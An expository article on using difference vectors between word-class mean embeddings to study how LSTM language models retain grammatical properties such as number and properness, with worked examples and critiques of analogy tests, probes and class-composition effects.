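# Difference Vectors for Grammatical Properties in Recurrent Language Models

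## Recurrent language models, word vectors and grammatical classes

A recurrent language model is a neural network that reads text one word at a time and, after each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The network represents each word in its vocabulary as a vector, a list of numbers, so grammatical properties such as being singular or plural may have a geometric form. The simplest candidate is a difference vector, which is the average vector of one class of words, such as plural nouns, minus the average vector of another, such as singular nouns.

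A group at KU Leuven in Belgium used difference vectors to measure how long a recurrent network retains a property of a word after processing it. Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues introduced the method in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis* (2018), and Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq extended it in *State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models* (2020). LSTM, or long short-term memory, is the standard design for recurrent networks. Most of today's large language models instead use the transformer, which accesses earlier words directly rather than carrying a running state from one word to the next.

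### Predicting the next word

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "the cat lies on the", a good model gives *mat* and *floor* fairly high probabilities and *because* a probability of almost zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of each word's probability given the words before it.

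Training requires no grammatical labels. At each position in a text, the network assigns a probability p to the word that actually comes next, and its loss is −log p. An optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. Any trace of classes such as nouns or plural nouns in the network's vectors therefore has to come from learning to predict the next word.

Language models are usually scored by perplexity. If a model gives probability P to a text of N words, its perplexity is P^(−1/N), and lower is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 100 words, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 100. Singh (2024), in the lecture notes *Natural Language Processing*, describes perplexity as a weighted average branching factor, the number of ways the text could continue. The main LSTM in Verwimp and colleagues' 2020 experiments had a perplexity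 of 103.8 on text held out from training.

Perplexity depends on the text as well as on the model. Verwimp and colleagues built an artificial language in which one symbol out of every sixteen is a random draw from eight possibilities and the other fifteen are fully predictable. The best possible perplexity on such a cycle is (1/8)^(−1/16), or about 1.14, because the fifteen predictable symbols outweigh the random one in the average. The same effect had made their earlier results look better than they were. A preprocessing bug in 2018 put two end-of-sentence symbols after every sentence, and the second was trivial to predict. Fixing the bug raised the main model's perplexity from 78.8 to 95.9.

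### Embeddings, states and gates

The network looks up each word's embedding, a vector stored as one row in a table of numbers. In the 2018 experiments, the vocabulary had 10,921 words and each embedding had 64 components, so the table held about 700,000 numbers. In the main models, these numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the other weights. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors, a regularity that Jurafsky and Martin trace to linguists of the 1950s. *Cat* and *cats* have separate rows, and nothing in the table initially marks them as forms of the same noun.

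The simplest recurrent network carries a single state vector and updates it at every word:

sₜ = tanh(W eₜ + U sₜ₋₁ + b)

Here eₜ is the embedding of the current word and sₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous one. W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and tanh maps each component to a value between −1 and 1. The network uses the same weights at every position. To make a prediction, it multiplies the state by another matrix to get a score for each word in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

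The hidden state of a recurrent network can in principle hold information from the very first word, but in practice it mostly reflects the last few. Jurafsky and Martin give two reasons for this in the 2026 draft of their chapter on recurrent networks. First, the same vector has to support the current prediction and carry forward the information needed for later ones. Second, during training the error signal passes backwards through a long series of multiplications, which often shrink it to zero.

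The LSTM splits the work between two vectors. The cell state c is the internal memory, and the hidden state h is the output from which the network predicts. Three gates control the traffic between them:

- forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f eₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
- input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i eₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)
- output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o eₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)
- candidate content: gₜ = tanh(W_g eₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)
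- cell state: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
- hidden state: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The function σ maps each component to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. A forget gate component close to 1 leaves the old content of the cell state almost unchanged, while one close to 0 removes it. The input gate sets how much of the candidate content enters the cell state, and the output gate sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. In the main Leuven models, each of these vectors has 256 components.

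Take the sentence "the cat lies on the mat", and suppose that the hidden state and cell state both start at zero. When the network reads the first *the*, the forget gate has nothing to scale, so the cell state is just i₁ ⊙ g₁. From h₁ the network spreads its probability over words that can follow an article. At *cat*, it scales down what *the* contributed and adds i₂ ⊙ g₂. The next word is a verb, and *lies* should now get more probability than *lie*. Once the network has read *lies*, it no longer has to choose between the two forms, and the forget gate may keep or discard what *cat* contributed. The network updates its state again at *on*. The second *the* has the same embedding as the first, but the preceding state is different, so the gates take different values and the word has a different effect. After *mat*, the cell state is c₆.

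By the time the network reaches *mat*, the content added to the cell state at *cat* has passed through four forget gates, leaving f₆ ⊙ f₅ ⊙ f₄ ⊙ f₃ ⊙ i₂ ⊙ g₂. A component retains 81 per cent of its original value if its forget gate was 0.95 at each step, and 6 per cent if the gate was 0.5. *Cat* also affects the state indirectly, because it changed h₂, which helped to set the gates and the candidate content at *lies*. Verwimp and colleagues use the same sentence to define the delay, the number of words between the input word and the state being examined. When the network is at *mat*, a delay of 0 refers to *mat* itself, a delay of 1 to the second *the*, and a delay of 4 to *cat*. Their state gradients, the derivatives of the state with respect to an earlier embedding, include both the direct and indirect effects.

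### Directions, projection and cosine similarity

Real embeddings have dozens or hundreds of components, but two are enough to show the geometry. Suppose *cat* has the embedding (1, 1), *cats* (4, 5), *dog* (2, 0) and *dogs* (5, 4). In both pairs, adding (3, 4) to the singular's embedding gives the plural's.

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared components, so (3, 4) has length √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing a vector by its length gives a vector of length 1 that points the same way, here (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching components. The dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 1.4 for *cat* and 1.2 for *dog*, but 6.4 for *cats* and 6.2 for *dogs*, so any threshold between 1.4 and 6.2 separates the singulars from the plurals. The dot product with the perpendicular vector (−0.8, 0.6) is −0.2 for both *cat* and *cats* and −1.6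 for both *dog* and *dogs*, so it distinguishes the two animals but not singular from plural.

In this toy space, number is a direction. A step in that direction turns any singular word into its plural without changing anything else about it, and a word's position along the direction shows whether it is singular or plural. The best-known claim of this kind, which concerns meaning, is that *king* minus *queen* roughly equals *man* minus *woman*, as if gender were one fixed displacement.

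Comparing two directions calls for a measure that ignores length. The dot product does not, because it grows as the vectors get longer, a bias that Singh notes in the same lectures. Cosine similarity removes the bias by dividing the dot product by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For example, the cosine similarity of (3, 4) and (0, 1) is 4/5 = 0.8.

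Projection gives the same cosine. Projecting (3, 4) onto the vertical axis gives the nearest point on that axis, (0, 4). This projection has length 4, and dividing by the original length of 5 again gives 0.8. The same method works for planes and larger subspaces. The vector (2, 3, 6) has length 7, and its projection onto the plane of the first two axes is (2, 3, 0), with length √13, or about 3.6. The cosine between the vector and the plane is therefore about 0.52, which is higher than the vector's cosine with either of the two axes alone.

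### Singular, plural, common and proper

Averaging the vectors of a class requires deciding which words belong to it. The classes in the Leuven experiments come from the Penn Treebank, a body of English text in which annotators tagged each word's part of speech by hand. Four of the tags cover singular and plural common nouns, which name kinds of things, and singular and plural proper nouns, which name particular people, places, organisations or dates.

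| | Common noun | Proper noun |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | NN: *cat*, *linguistics* | NNP: *John*, *U.S.* |
| Plural | NNS: *cats*, *police* | NNPS: *Sundays*, *the English* |

Verwimp and colleagues (2020) split these four groups into singular (NN and NNP) and plural (NNS and NNPS), and also into common (NN and NNS) and proper (NNP and NNPS).

The tags follow grammar more closely than meaning. In *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project*, Santorini (1990) told annotators to decide a noun's number by the verb form it takes. *Linguistics* is singular despite its final *-s*, because it takes a singular verb, as in "linguistics is a difficult field". *Jury* is singular although a jury has many members, and *police* is plural although it has no plural ending. The guidelines make one exception, for amounts. In "three years is a long time", *years* gets the plural tag although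 the verb is singular. The NN tag also covers mass nouns, such as *water*, which have no ordinary plural.

This criterion is convenient for work on next-word prediction because, except for amounts, the tag records exactly the information about a noun that the network needs to predict the right verb form. However, tags are assigned to words in context, while each vocabulary entry has only one embedding. Santorini tags *mechanics* as singular in "mechanics is an established discipline" and as plural in "the mechanics of the system are complex", but both uses share the same row of the embedding table.

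### Why number has to last until the verb

English verbs agree with their subjects, which often come several words earlier. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The flights the airline was canceling were full". When the network has to predict *were*, it has just read *canceling*, and it read *flights* four words before that. The singular noun *airline* is closer, so a network whose state held only the nearest noun would favour *was*.

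Such a mistake increases the training loss. Suppose a network with the right number in its state would give *were* a probability of 0.2, but without it splits that 0.2 evenly between *was* and *were*. The loss at *were* then rises by log 2, about 0.69. Every sentence with a verb that shows agreement can add a little to the loss in this way, so training favours weights that carry number from the subject to the verb. Agreement does not similarly favour carrying the common-proper distinction, because *John* and *the cat* take the same verb forms.

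Lakretz and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, point out that besides storing a subject's number, the network must track which verb belongs to which subject, because that determines how long to store the number and when to replace it. In the airline sentence, it has to produce *was* for *airline* while storing the plural number of *flights* for later. LSTMs learn much of this from next-word prediction alone, according to the experiments reviewed in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), though they still make agreement errors.

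### From a vector to a claim about the network

A difference vector describes the embedding table. Concluding from it that a network tracks a grammatical property takes four steps.

1. **The property is a direction in embedding space.** Changing a noun from singular to plural moves its embedding by roughly the same vector, whichever noun it is.
2. **The difference of class means finds that direction.** Averaging over many nouns cancels what is peculiar to each of them, and subtracting one average from the other leaves what separates the classes.
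3. **The state keeps that direction over some delay.** If a small change to a word's embedding along the difference vector still alters the state several words later, the state has kept the property for that long.
4. **The network uses what it keeps.** The trace of the property in the state affects later predictions, such as the choice between *was* and *were*. Verwimp and colleagues make this an explicit assumption: when a word strongly influences the state a few words later, they take it to play an important part in the model's prediction.

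## The difference between two class means as a direction

For two classes of words, a and b, Verwimp and colleagues defined the difference vector in 2018 as

d = ēₐ − ē_b

where ēₐ and ē_b are the mean embeddings of all the words in each class. In 2020 they also scaled the vector to length 1 and transformed the embedding space so that it varies equally in every direction. Exchanging the two classes reverses the sign of d, which does not affect any of their measurements.

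Any two sets of words have a difference vector, even two random halves of the vocabulary that no property distinguishes. To justify treating d as the direction of a grammatical property, Verwimp and colleagues relied on earlier findings about word analogies and on a linear classifier that they trained on the same classes.

### The evidence from analogies

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the word vectors of a recurrent language model. They found that pairs of words in the same relation differ by similar offsets, so that *apples* − *apple* is close to *cars* − *car*. To measure this regularity, they compiled 8,000 questions of the form "a is to a* as b is to what?", covering the inflection of adjectives, nouns and verbs, including singular and plural nouns. To answer "*apple* is to *apples* as *car* is to what?",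 they computed *car* − *apple* + *apples* and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the result, leaving out the three words in the question. The best vectors gave the right answer to almost 40 per cent of the questions, while a random guess from the vocabulary would almost never be right.

A correct answer does not require parallel offsets, however. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that if all vectors have length 1, the method picks the word x that maximises

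cos(x, *car*) − cos(x, *apple*) + cos(x, *apples*)

A word can score well on this sum just by resembling *car* and *apples*. Levy and Goldberg trained their own embeddings on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and got 54 per cent of the same test set right with this method. When they instead chose the word whose offset from b was most nearly parallel to the offset from a to a*, accuracy fell to 9 per cent. Part of that fall comes from searching 189,533 words, many of which lie in the right direction from *car* but far away from it. On a third test, which supplied a short list of related candidates, direction alone got 45 per cent right, compared with 38 per cent for the usual arithmetic.

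Plurals were an especially weak case. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, answered plural questions by returning the nearest neighbour of b and ignoring the other two words. This was right 70 per cent of the time, and even subtracting the offset instead of adding it was right 45 per cent of the time. Across all types of question, the standard arithmetic also depended on excluding the question words from the possible answers. Without that rule, the top answer was b itself in 93 per cent of cases. Linzen concluded that the plural questions may measure how close a plural is to its singular, which is little evidence that the offset is the same for every noun.

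Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, asked whether the regularity itself had survived these objections to the test. Write o_a for the offset a* − a and o_b for b* − b. Apart from the lengths of the vectors, the score of the right answer is

(b + o_a) · b* = b · b* + o_a · o_b + o_a · b

Only the middle term depends on whether the two offsets are parallel. In embeddings trained on Google News, Fournier and colleagues found that the first term, the similarity within a pair, was large compared with the other two. The middle term was still positive on average in all 40 relations, each with 50 word pairs.

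A positive value can still arise without any regular link between the members of a pair. If singular nouns occupy one region of the space and plural nouns another, every offset runs from the first region to the second, so even offsets between mismatched words such as *cat* and *dogs* are roughly parallel. Fournier and colleagues therefore computed the cosine similarity between every two true offsets for each relation, did the same for 50 shuffled sets, and measured how well a threshold could separate the true similarities from the shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 means the two groups are indistinguishable, and 1 means they separate completely. By this measure, several widely used embeddings encode regular relations between the members of a pair.

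The original claim thus holds in a weaker form, in which offsets for the same relation share a component but are far from identical. This is less certain for the Leuven embeddings, since the main network learned them from only 900,000 words of text.

### Pairs, classes and occurrences

An analogy uses the offset of a single pair, while the difference vector compares whole classes. Between the two lies the mean of many paired offsets. If every singular in the list has its plural in the list and vice versa, this mean equals the difference of the class means:

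(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − sᵢ) = p̄ − s̄

In the toy embeddings from the previous section, *cat* is (1, 1), *cats* is (4, 5), *dog* is (2, 0) and *dogs* is (5, 4). Both singular-to-plural offsets are (3, 4), and so is the plural mean (4.5, 4.5) minus the singular mean (1.5, 0.5). If *cat* is wrongly paired with *dogs* and *dog* with *cats*, the offsets become (4, 3) and (2, 5), whose cosine similarity is only 0.85, but their mean is still (3, 4). The difference of class means therefore does not depend on the pairing that Fournier and colleagues tested. It would be the same in a space where singulars and plurals formed two separate clusters and a step along d took *cat* no closer to *cats* than to any other plural.

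The two kinds of average can differ when some words have no partner. Suppose the singular class also contains *water*, at (0, 5). The singular mean moves to (1, 2) and the class difference becomes (3.5, 2.5), while the mean of the two paired offsets stays at (3, 4). The angle of about 18 degrees between them has nothing to do with grammatical number. Verwimp and colleagues used the class difference, which needs only a list of tags and can include every noun, but uneven class composition can shift d in this way.

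Averaging helps bring out the component that offsets share. Suppose that 50 offsets, each scaled to length 1, have an average cosine similarity of 0.2 with one another. The squared length of their mean is 1/50 + (49/50) × 0.2, or about 0.22, so the mean has length 0.46, which is also the average cosine similarity between a single offset and the mean direction. The mean is a much better guide to the typical offset than any one pair, although each noun's offset still differs from it considerably.

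The class means can also be averaged over either word types or occurrences. An average over types gives each vocabulary entry the same weight, which is the plain reading of Verwimp and colleagues' definition. An average over occurrences counts a word each time it appears in the text. If *cat* appeared nine times for every appearance of *dog*, the singular mean over occurrences would be (1.1, 0.9) instead of (1.5, 0.5), and frequent nouns would dominate d. An advantage of counting occurrences is that a word such as *mechanics*, which can be singular or plural, contributes to each class in proportion to its use, whereas with types we must decide where it belongs.

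Averaging states instead of embeddings would produce a different vector, because a state also reflects the preceding words. Plural nouns often follow words like *these* and *many*, so a difference between mean states would include traces of those words. In the main Leuven network, this difference would also have four times as many components as an embedding, so it could not be compared with directions in embedding space.

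Researchers who work with transformers often average internal vectors, and they can limit the influence of context by pairing inputs. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) gave a model each question twice, once followed by an answer that showed some behaviour and once by an answer that did not. They recorded the internal vector at the answer, took the difference within each pair, and averaged these differences. Because the question is the same within each pair, its direct contribution largely cancels.

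### The direction that best separates two classes

A linear classifier also yields a direction, given by its weight vector w. It assigns a word to one of two classes depending on whether the dot product of w and the word's embedding e exceeds a threshold. In general, w and the difference vector point in different directions.

Suppose that the embeddings in each class follow a normal distribution, with means μ₁ and μ₂, and that both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each component and how the components vary together. Suppose also that the classes are equally common. The best guess is then class 1 whenever

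(e − μ₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ₁) < (e − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ₂)

Multiplying out both sides produces the term eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e twice, and it cancels. What remains is

(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ e > ½ (μ₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ₁ − μ₂ᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ₂)

The right-hand side is a constant, so the best classifier is linear, with weight vector

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)

The linear discriminant direction is the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix Σ. It is the same as the direction of the mean difference if the components are uncorrelated within each class and have equal variance, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ then changes only the vector's length. Otherwise the two directions usually differ.

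Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a two-dimensional example. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the mean difference is (3, 0) and the second component carries no information about the class on its own. Within each class, the first component has variance 1.02, the second has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, which gives

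w = (1/0.063) × (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

The classifier's weight vector w is proportional to (1, 2). The classifier gives twice as much weight to the component on which the classes do not differ, and the angle between w and the mean difference is 63 degrees.

Giving weight to the second component improves the classification. Along the mean difference, the class means are 3 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 1.01, so a threshold halfway between the means classifies 93 per cent of cases correctly. The dot product with (1, 2) keeps the means 3 apart but reduces the standard deviation to 0.65, which raises accuracy to 99 per cent. Within each class, a high first component tends to go with a low second one, so adding the second component cancels much of the variation in the first.

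### Patterns and filters

Haufe and colleagues wrote about brain recordings, where researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of where a signal occurs. In their simplest example, one sensor picks up the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the disturbance. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Someone reading these weights as a map might wrongly conclude that the second sensor also detects the signal.

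They distinguish between a pattern, which describes how strongly a signal appears in each component of the data, and a filter, which describes how to combine the components to extract the signal. For a single signal, the pattern that corresponds to a filter w is

a ∝ Σₓ w

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the data, both classes together. In the two-dimensional example, with classes of equal size, the distance between the means adds 2.25 to the variance of the first component. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 2) then gives (3.27 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (2.67, 0), which points along the mean difference again.

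Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 data sets with 64 components and a known pattern. The weights of three logistic regression classifiers correlated with the true pattern at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76, depending on how the training penalised large weights. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlations to 0.96 or more.

In these terms, a difference vector is a pattern and a classifier's weight vector is a filter. A pattern suits the Leuven experiments, which estimate how the state responds when a word's embedding moves. Moving an embedding along the mean difference imitates the average change from singular to plural, whereas moving it along (1, 2) in the example would mostly alter a component on which singulars and plurals do not differ.

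The filter should do better at sorting words into classes, however, and an experiment with real embeddings supports this. Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, looked for a single direction along which words vary in sentiment or concreteness. Their method, DensRay, takes the difference between every two words in the training list and picks the direction along which the squared projections of these differences are large between classes and small within a class. If the two classes are the same size and both kinds of difference are weighted equally, the variation within classes cancels and the solution is exactly the mean difference.

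Their test on English concreteness comes close to this condition, because they split the training words at the median score. Rankings of unseen words along the mean-difference direction had a correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.64 for the weight vector of a linear classifier. The averages over all eight tests were 0.58 and 0.62, so in these embeddings the mean difference is only modestly less accurate than a trained classifier.

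### The separability check

Before using a difference vector, Verwimp and colleagues checked whether a linear classifier could tell the two classes apart from their embeddings. They called this a sanity check on treating the property as a difference vector. They used logistic regression, which fits w and the threshold directly to labelled examples, and tried several training settings for each distinction. The 2020 results for the main network's embeddings follow, in per cent correct.

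| Distinction | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural nouns | 85.7 | 88.2 |
| Common and proper nouns | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| Genitive and other nouns (*cat's*, *cat*) | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Third-person singular and other present verbs (*eats*, *eat*) | 70.5 | 71.5 |
| Present and past tense (*eat*, *ate*) | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Present and past participles (*eating*, *eaten*) | 73.9 | 79.6 |

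Verwimp and colleagues judged the results high for nouns and lower but acceptable for verbs. None of the classes is perfectly separable, and the amount of training text seems to matter. In the 2018 experiments, validation accuracy for number was 87.1 per cent with embeddings from a language model trained on the Penn Treebank and 96.3 per cent with embeddings from one trained on 110 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*.

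These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how common each class is, and neither paper reports the accuracy of always picking the larger class. If four nouns in five were singular, always answering "singular" would be right 80 per cent of the time, and a classifier with a test accuracy of 88.2 per cent would make only about two-fifths fewer errors. If the classes were equal in size, it would make about three-quarters fewer errors than always giving the same answer.

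The classifier assigned adjectives to the base, comparative or superlative form with 95.9 per cent accuracy on the test set, well above the result for number. But comparatives and superlatives together make up only 1 per cent of the words in the training text, so a classifier that always answered "base form" would probably have scored well too.

A second worry, raised by Hewitt and Liang (2019) in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, is that a probe may reach high accuracy by memorising the labels of individual words, even if the vectors do not represent the property systematically. They therefore train the same kind of probe on a control task, where each word type has a random label that the probe can learn only by memorising words. They call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity, and recommend reporting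 it alongside accuracy.

Verwimp and colleagues did not run a control task, but their classifier can memorise only a limited number of labels. With 64 weights and a threshold, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of 65 embeddings in general position, and the vocabulary contains far more nouns than that. How much memorisation could help also depends on the held-out data. If the validation and test sets contain words that the classifier never saw in training, it could not predict random labels for them, and accuracy above the majority baseline would be evidence of a general boundary. If they contain new occurrences of familiar words, the classifier could improve its accuracy by memorising the labels of a few dozen very frequent nouns.

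The papers do not specify which of these they used, but the adverb results hint at small sets of distinct words. The classifier for three kinds of adverb scored exactly 100 per cent on validation and 94.4 per cent on test, and a perfect score would be surprising over thousands of occurrences, some of them ambiguous.

Even if a classifier scores perfectly on new words, the mean difference d may separate the classes poorly, because the classifier's direction w can differ from d. Perfect linear separation guarantees only that the class means differ and that the angle between d and w is less than 90 degrees, since all the words of one class lie above the threshold along w and all those of the other lie below it. In the two-sensor example, suppose the signal is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while the disturbance has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The weights (1, −1) classify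 every case correctly. The mean difference is (2, 0), and along that direction the disturbance is so much larger than the signal that the best threshold is right only 54 per cent of the time.

Such an extreme case seems unlikely for number, because Dufter and Schütze's direction performed only slightly worse than a trained classifier. The 2020 rescaling of the embedding space should also narrow the gap, although it equalises variance over the whole vocabulary and can leave correlations among the nouns. But the accuracies in the table are for w, while the later experiments use d.

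A more direct check would project each noun onto d and measure how far the two classes overlap. Braun and colleagues did this for 36 behaviours, using the internal vectors of Llama 2, a transformer language model. They placed the two class means at +1 and −1 and examined the spread around them. The classes formed tight, separate clusters for some behaviours but overlapped heavily for others, even though the calculation had produced a mean difference in every case.

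Adding the mean difference to the model's internal vectors shifted its answers more strongly and consistently towards the intended behaviour when the groups were well separated along the direction of that difference. It also worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Depending on the behaviour, between 3 and 50 per cent of the answers moved the wrong way.

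## What else a difference vector contains

The difference between two class means includes every property in which the classes differ on average, not only the one that defines them. Suppose that an embedding is a sum of contributions, e = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …, where vₖ is the direction of property k and zₖ is the word's value for that property. Averaging over classes a and b and subtracting gives

d = (z̄₁ᵃ − z̄₁ᵇ) v₁ + (z̄₂ᵃ − z̄₂ᵇ) v₂ + …

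A property drops out of d only if its average value is the same in both classes. Singular and plural nouns differ in number by definition, but they may also differ in frequency, meaning and the proportion that are names.

### The angle between the two noun vectors

In 2018, Verwimp and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between two difference vectors, singular minus plural and common minus proper. The similarity was −0.59 in the network that learned its own embeddings and −0.57 in a second network, whose embeddings came from the much larger *Wall Street Journal* corpus. They concluded that "there is a clear distinction between them".

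The two vectors are different, but vectors for unrelated properties should have a cosine similarity near 0. For two random directions in 64 dimensions, cosine similarity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√64 = 0.125, so −0.59 is almost five standard deviations from the mean. The true spread is probably wider, since embeddings tend to vary more in some directions than in others, but −0.59 would still be a large overlap. The sign depends only on the order of subtraction, so proper minus common would give +0.59. With either sign, about a third of each vector's squared length lies along the other vector.

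### How class composition could produce −0.59

Plural names such as *Sundays* are rare, and this alone could produce an overlap of that size. The calculation below assumes that number and properness (whether a noun is common or proper) each add one fixed step to an embedding, and that the two steps are perpendicular and equally long. The first coordinate is 1 for singular nouns and 0 for plural, and the second is 1 for proper nouns and 0 for common. The shares are rounded from counts of running words in the Penn Treebank.

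| Group | Share of nouns | Mean position |
|---|---|---|
| NN (*cat*) | 46% | (1, 0) |
| NNS (*cats*) | 21% | (0, 0) |
| NNP (*John*) | 32% | (1, 1) |
| NNPS (*Sundays*) | 1% | (0, 1) |

Among the singular nouns, 32 out of 78 are proper, so their mean is (1, 0.410). Among the plural nouns, only 1 out of 22 is proper, so their mean is (0, 0.045). Singular minus plural is therefore

(1, 0.410) − (0, 0.045) = (1, 0.365)

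This vector contains the whole step from plural to singular, plus 0.365 of the step from common to proper. Similarly, 46 of the 67 common nouns and 32 of the 33 proper nouns are singular, so common minus proper is

(0.687, 0) − (0.970, 1) = (−0.283, −1)

This one contains −0.283 of the step from plural to singular. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is

(−0.283 − 0.365) / (√(1 + 0.365²) × √(0.283² + 1)) ≈ −0.59

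Published tag counts give nearly the same answer. According to a table published by Packt, the Penn Treebank sample that comes with NLTK, a Python toolkit for language processing, has 13,166 occurrences of NN, 6,047 of NNS, 9,410 of NNP and 244 of NNPS. With these counts, the unwanted components are 0.38 and −0.29, and the cosine similarity is −0.60. For the whole treebank, *Bird's Eye* (2021), a paper on probing for linguistic structure, gives 146,228 occurrences of NN, 65,867 of NNS and 101,427 of NNP. It lists only the ten most frequent tags, which don't include NNPS. If the ratio of plural to singular names is the same as in the NLTK sample, the cosine similarity is −0.59.

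These figures are calculated from the stated assumptions, not measured from the Leuven embeddings. They show that class composition could explain the reported value even if the network represents number and properness in perpendicular directions. Plural names make up about 1 per cent of all nouns. If the two properties were statistically independent among nouns, that share would be about 7 per cent (22% × 33%), and there would be no overlap.

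The assumption of equal lengths matters little, because with perpendicular steps and these shares, the cosine similarity is −0.58 or lower whatever the lengths. The assumption of perpendicular steps matters more. If the cosine similarity between the step from plural to singular and the step from common to proper were 0.3, the result would be −0.75, and if it were −0.3, the result would be −0.35.

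The tag counts are also for running words, while Verwimp and colleagues may have averaged over distinct vocabulary entries. The shares would then differ, but plural names would presumably still be scarce. With made-up shares of 40, 25, 33 and 2 per cent, the cosine similarity would be −0.63.

In the 2018 results, the two networks' cosine similarities were within 0.02 of each other, even though their embeddings came from different training methods and different amounts of text. This fits this explanation well, because the networks shared the same set of tagged nouns. A real link between number and properness in English usage could also have produced similar values in both.

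Such an overlap also affects measurements of memory. The state gradient is a matrix, so multiplying it by a sum of two vectors gives the same result as multiplying it by each vector and adding the products. Suppose a network had completely forgotten a noun's number but kept its properness. In the worked example, a step of length 1 along singular minus plural would still change the state by 34 per cent as much as an equal step along the pure properness direction, so the network would appear to remember number.

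### Balancing the classes

The overlap disappears if number is compared separately within common and proper nouns and the two differences then get equal weight:

d_number = ½ [(NN − NNS) + (NNP − NNPS)]

Here each tag stands for the mean embedding of its group. Each bracket compares common nouns with common nouns or proper nouns with proper nouns, so properness cancels. In the worked example, both brackets equal (1, 0), and so does their average. The matching vector for properness is ½ [(NN − NNP) + (NNS − NNPS)] = (0, −1), and the cosine similarity of the two balanced vectors is 0. If the underlying steps were not perpendicular, the angle between the balanced vectors would equal the angle between those steps.

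Equal weighting increases random error, because half of the result then depends on a comparison with very few plural names. If words scatter around their group means by the same amount in every group, then with shares of 46, 21, 32 and 1 percent, the random error in the balanced number vector is about 2.2 times as large as in the ordinary one.

A less noisy method subtracts the mean of all common nouns from each common noun and the mean of all proper nouns from each proper noun, then takes singular minus plural. This also removes properness, but it gives the common nouns 94 per cent of the weight because they provide nearly all the information about number. The random error is only 6 per cent larger than for the ordinary difference vector. The two methods agree if number has the same effect on common and proper nouns. Otherwise they estimate different averages, and the average from this method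 mostly describes common nouns.

### Word frequency

Balancing by tag does not control for properties that the tags do not record, such as word frequency. Individual names are usually rarer than common nouns. *Market* appears throughout a financial newspaper, while an executive's surname may appear in a single article.

Training can turn a difference in word frequency into a difference between embeddings. Each word has its own row in the embedding table, so a noun that occurs a thousand times in the training text gets about a hundred times as many updates as a name that occurs ten times. In the main Leuven network, the name's embedding probably stays closer to its random starting point. Averaging over a class largely cancels the random starting points, but not any movement that frequent words share. The common-minus-proper vector could therefore point partly from rare words to frequent ones.

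However, frequency is not a promising explanation for the cosine similarity of −0.59. If singular nouns are more frequent than plural nouns, and common nouns more frequent than proper nouns, frequency enters both difference vectors with the same sign. This raises their cosine similarity and could hide part of a negative overlap. In the worked example, a frequency component of 0.3 in each vector would change the result from −0.59 to −0.47.

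Differences in word frequency are a more serious problem when comparing how long a network keeps each property, because rare words have a larger effect on the state of these LSTMs. A simple safeguard is to sort the nouns into bands of similar frequency, compute the difference vector within each band and average the results. The 2018 paper did not control for frequency in this way.

### Plurals that depend on the noun's meaning

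Even with perfectly balanced classes, a single vector may describe most individual nouns badly. In *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization*, Shafaei-Bajestan, Moradipour-Tari and colleagues (2022) examined 14,699 singular-plural noun pairs from American television news, leaving out proper names and irregular plurals. For each pair, they subtracted the singular's vector from the plural's, using 300-dimensional word2vec embeddings that a simple neural network had learned from Google News text.

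The individual offsets had a median length of 2.88, but their mean had a length of only 0.64. On average, an offset therefore extends 0.64 in the direction of the mean. An offset of median length that extends this far has a cosine similarity of about 0.22 with the mean, or an angle of 77 degrees. Only about 5 per cent of its squared length lies along the mean, and the rest differs from noun to noun.

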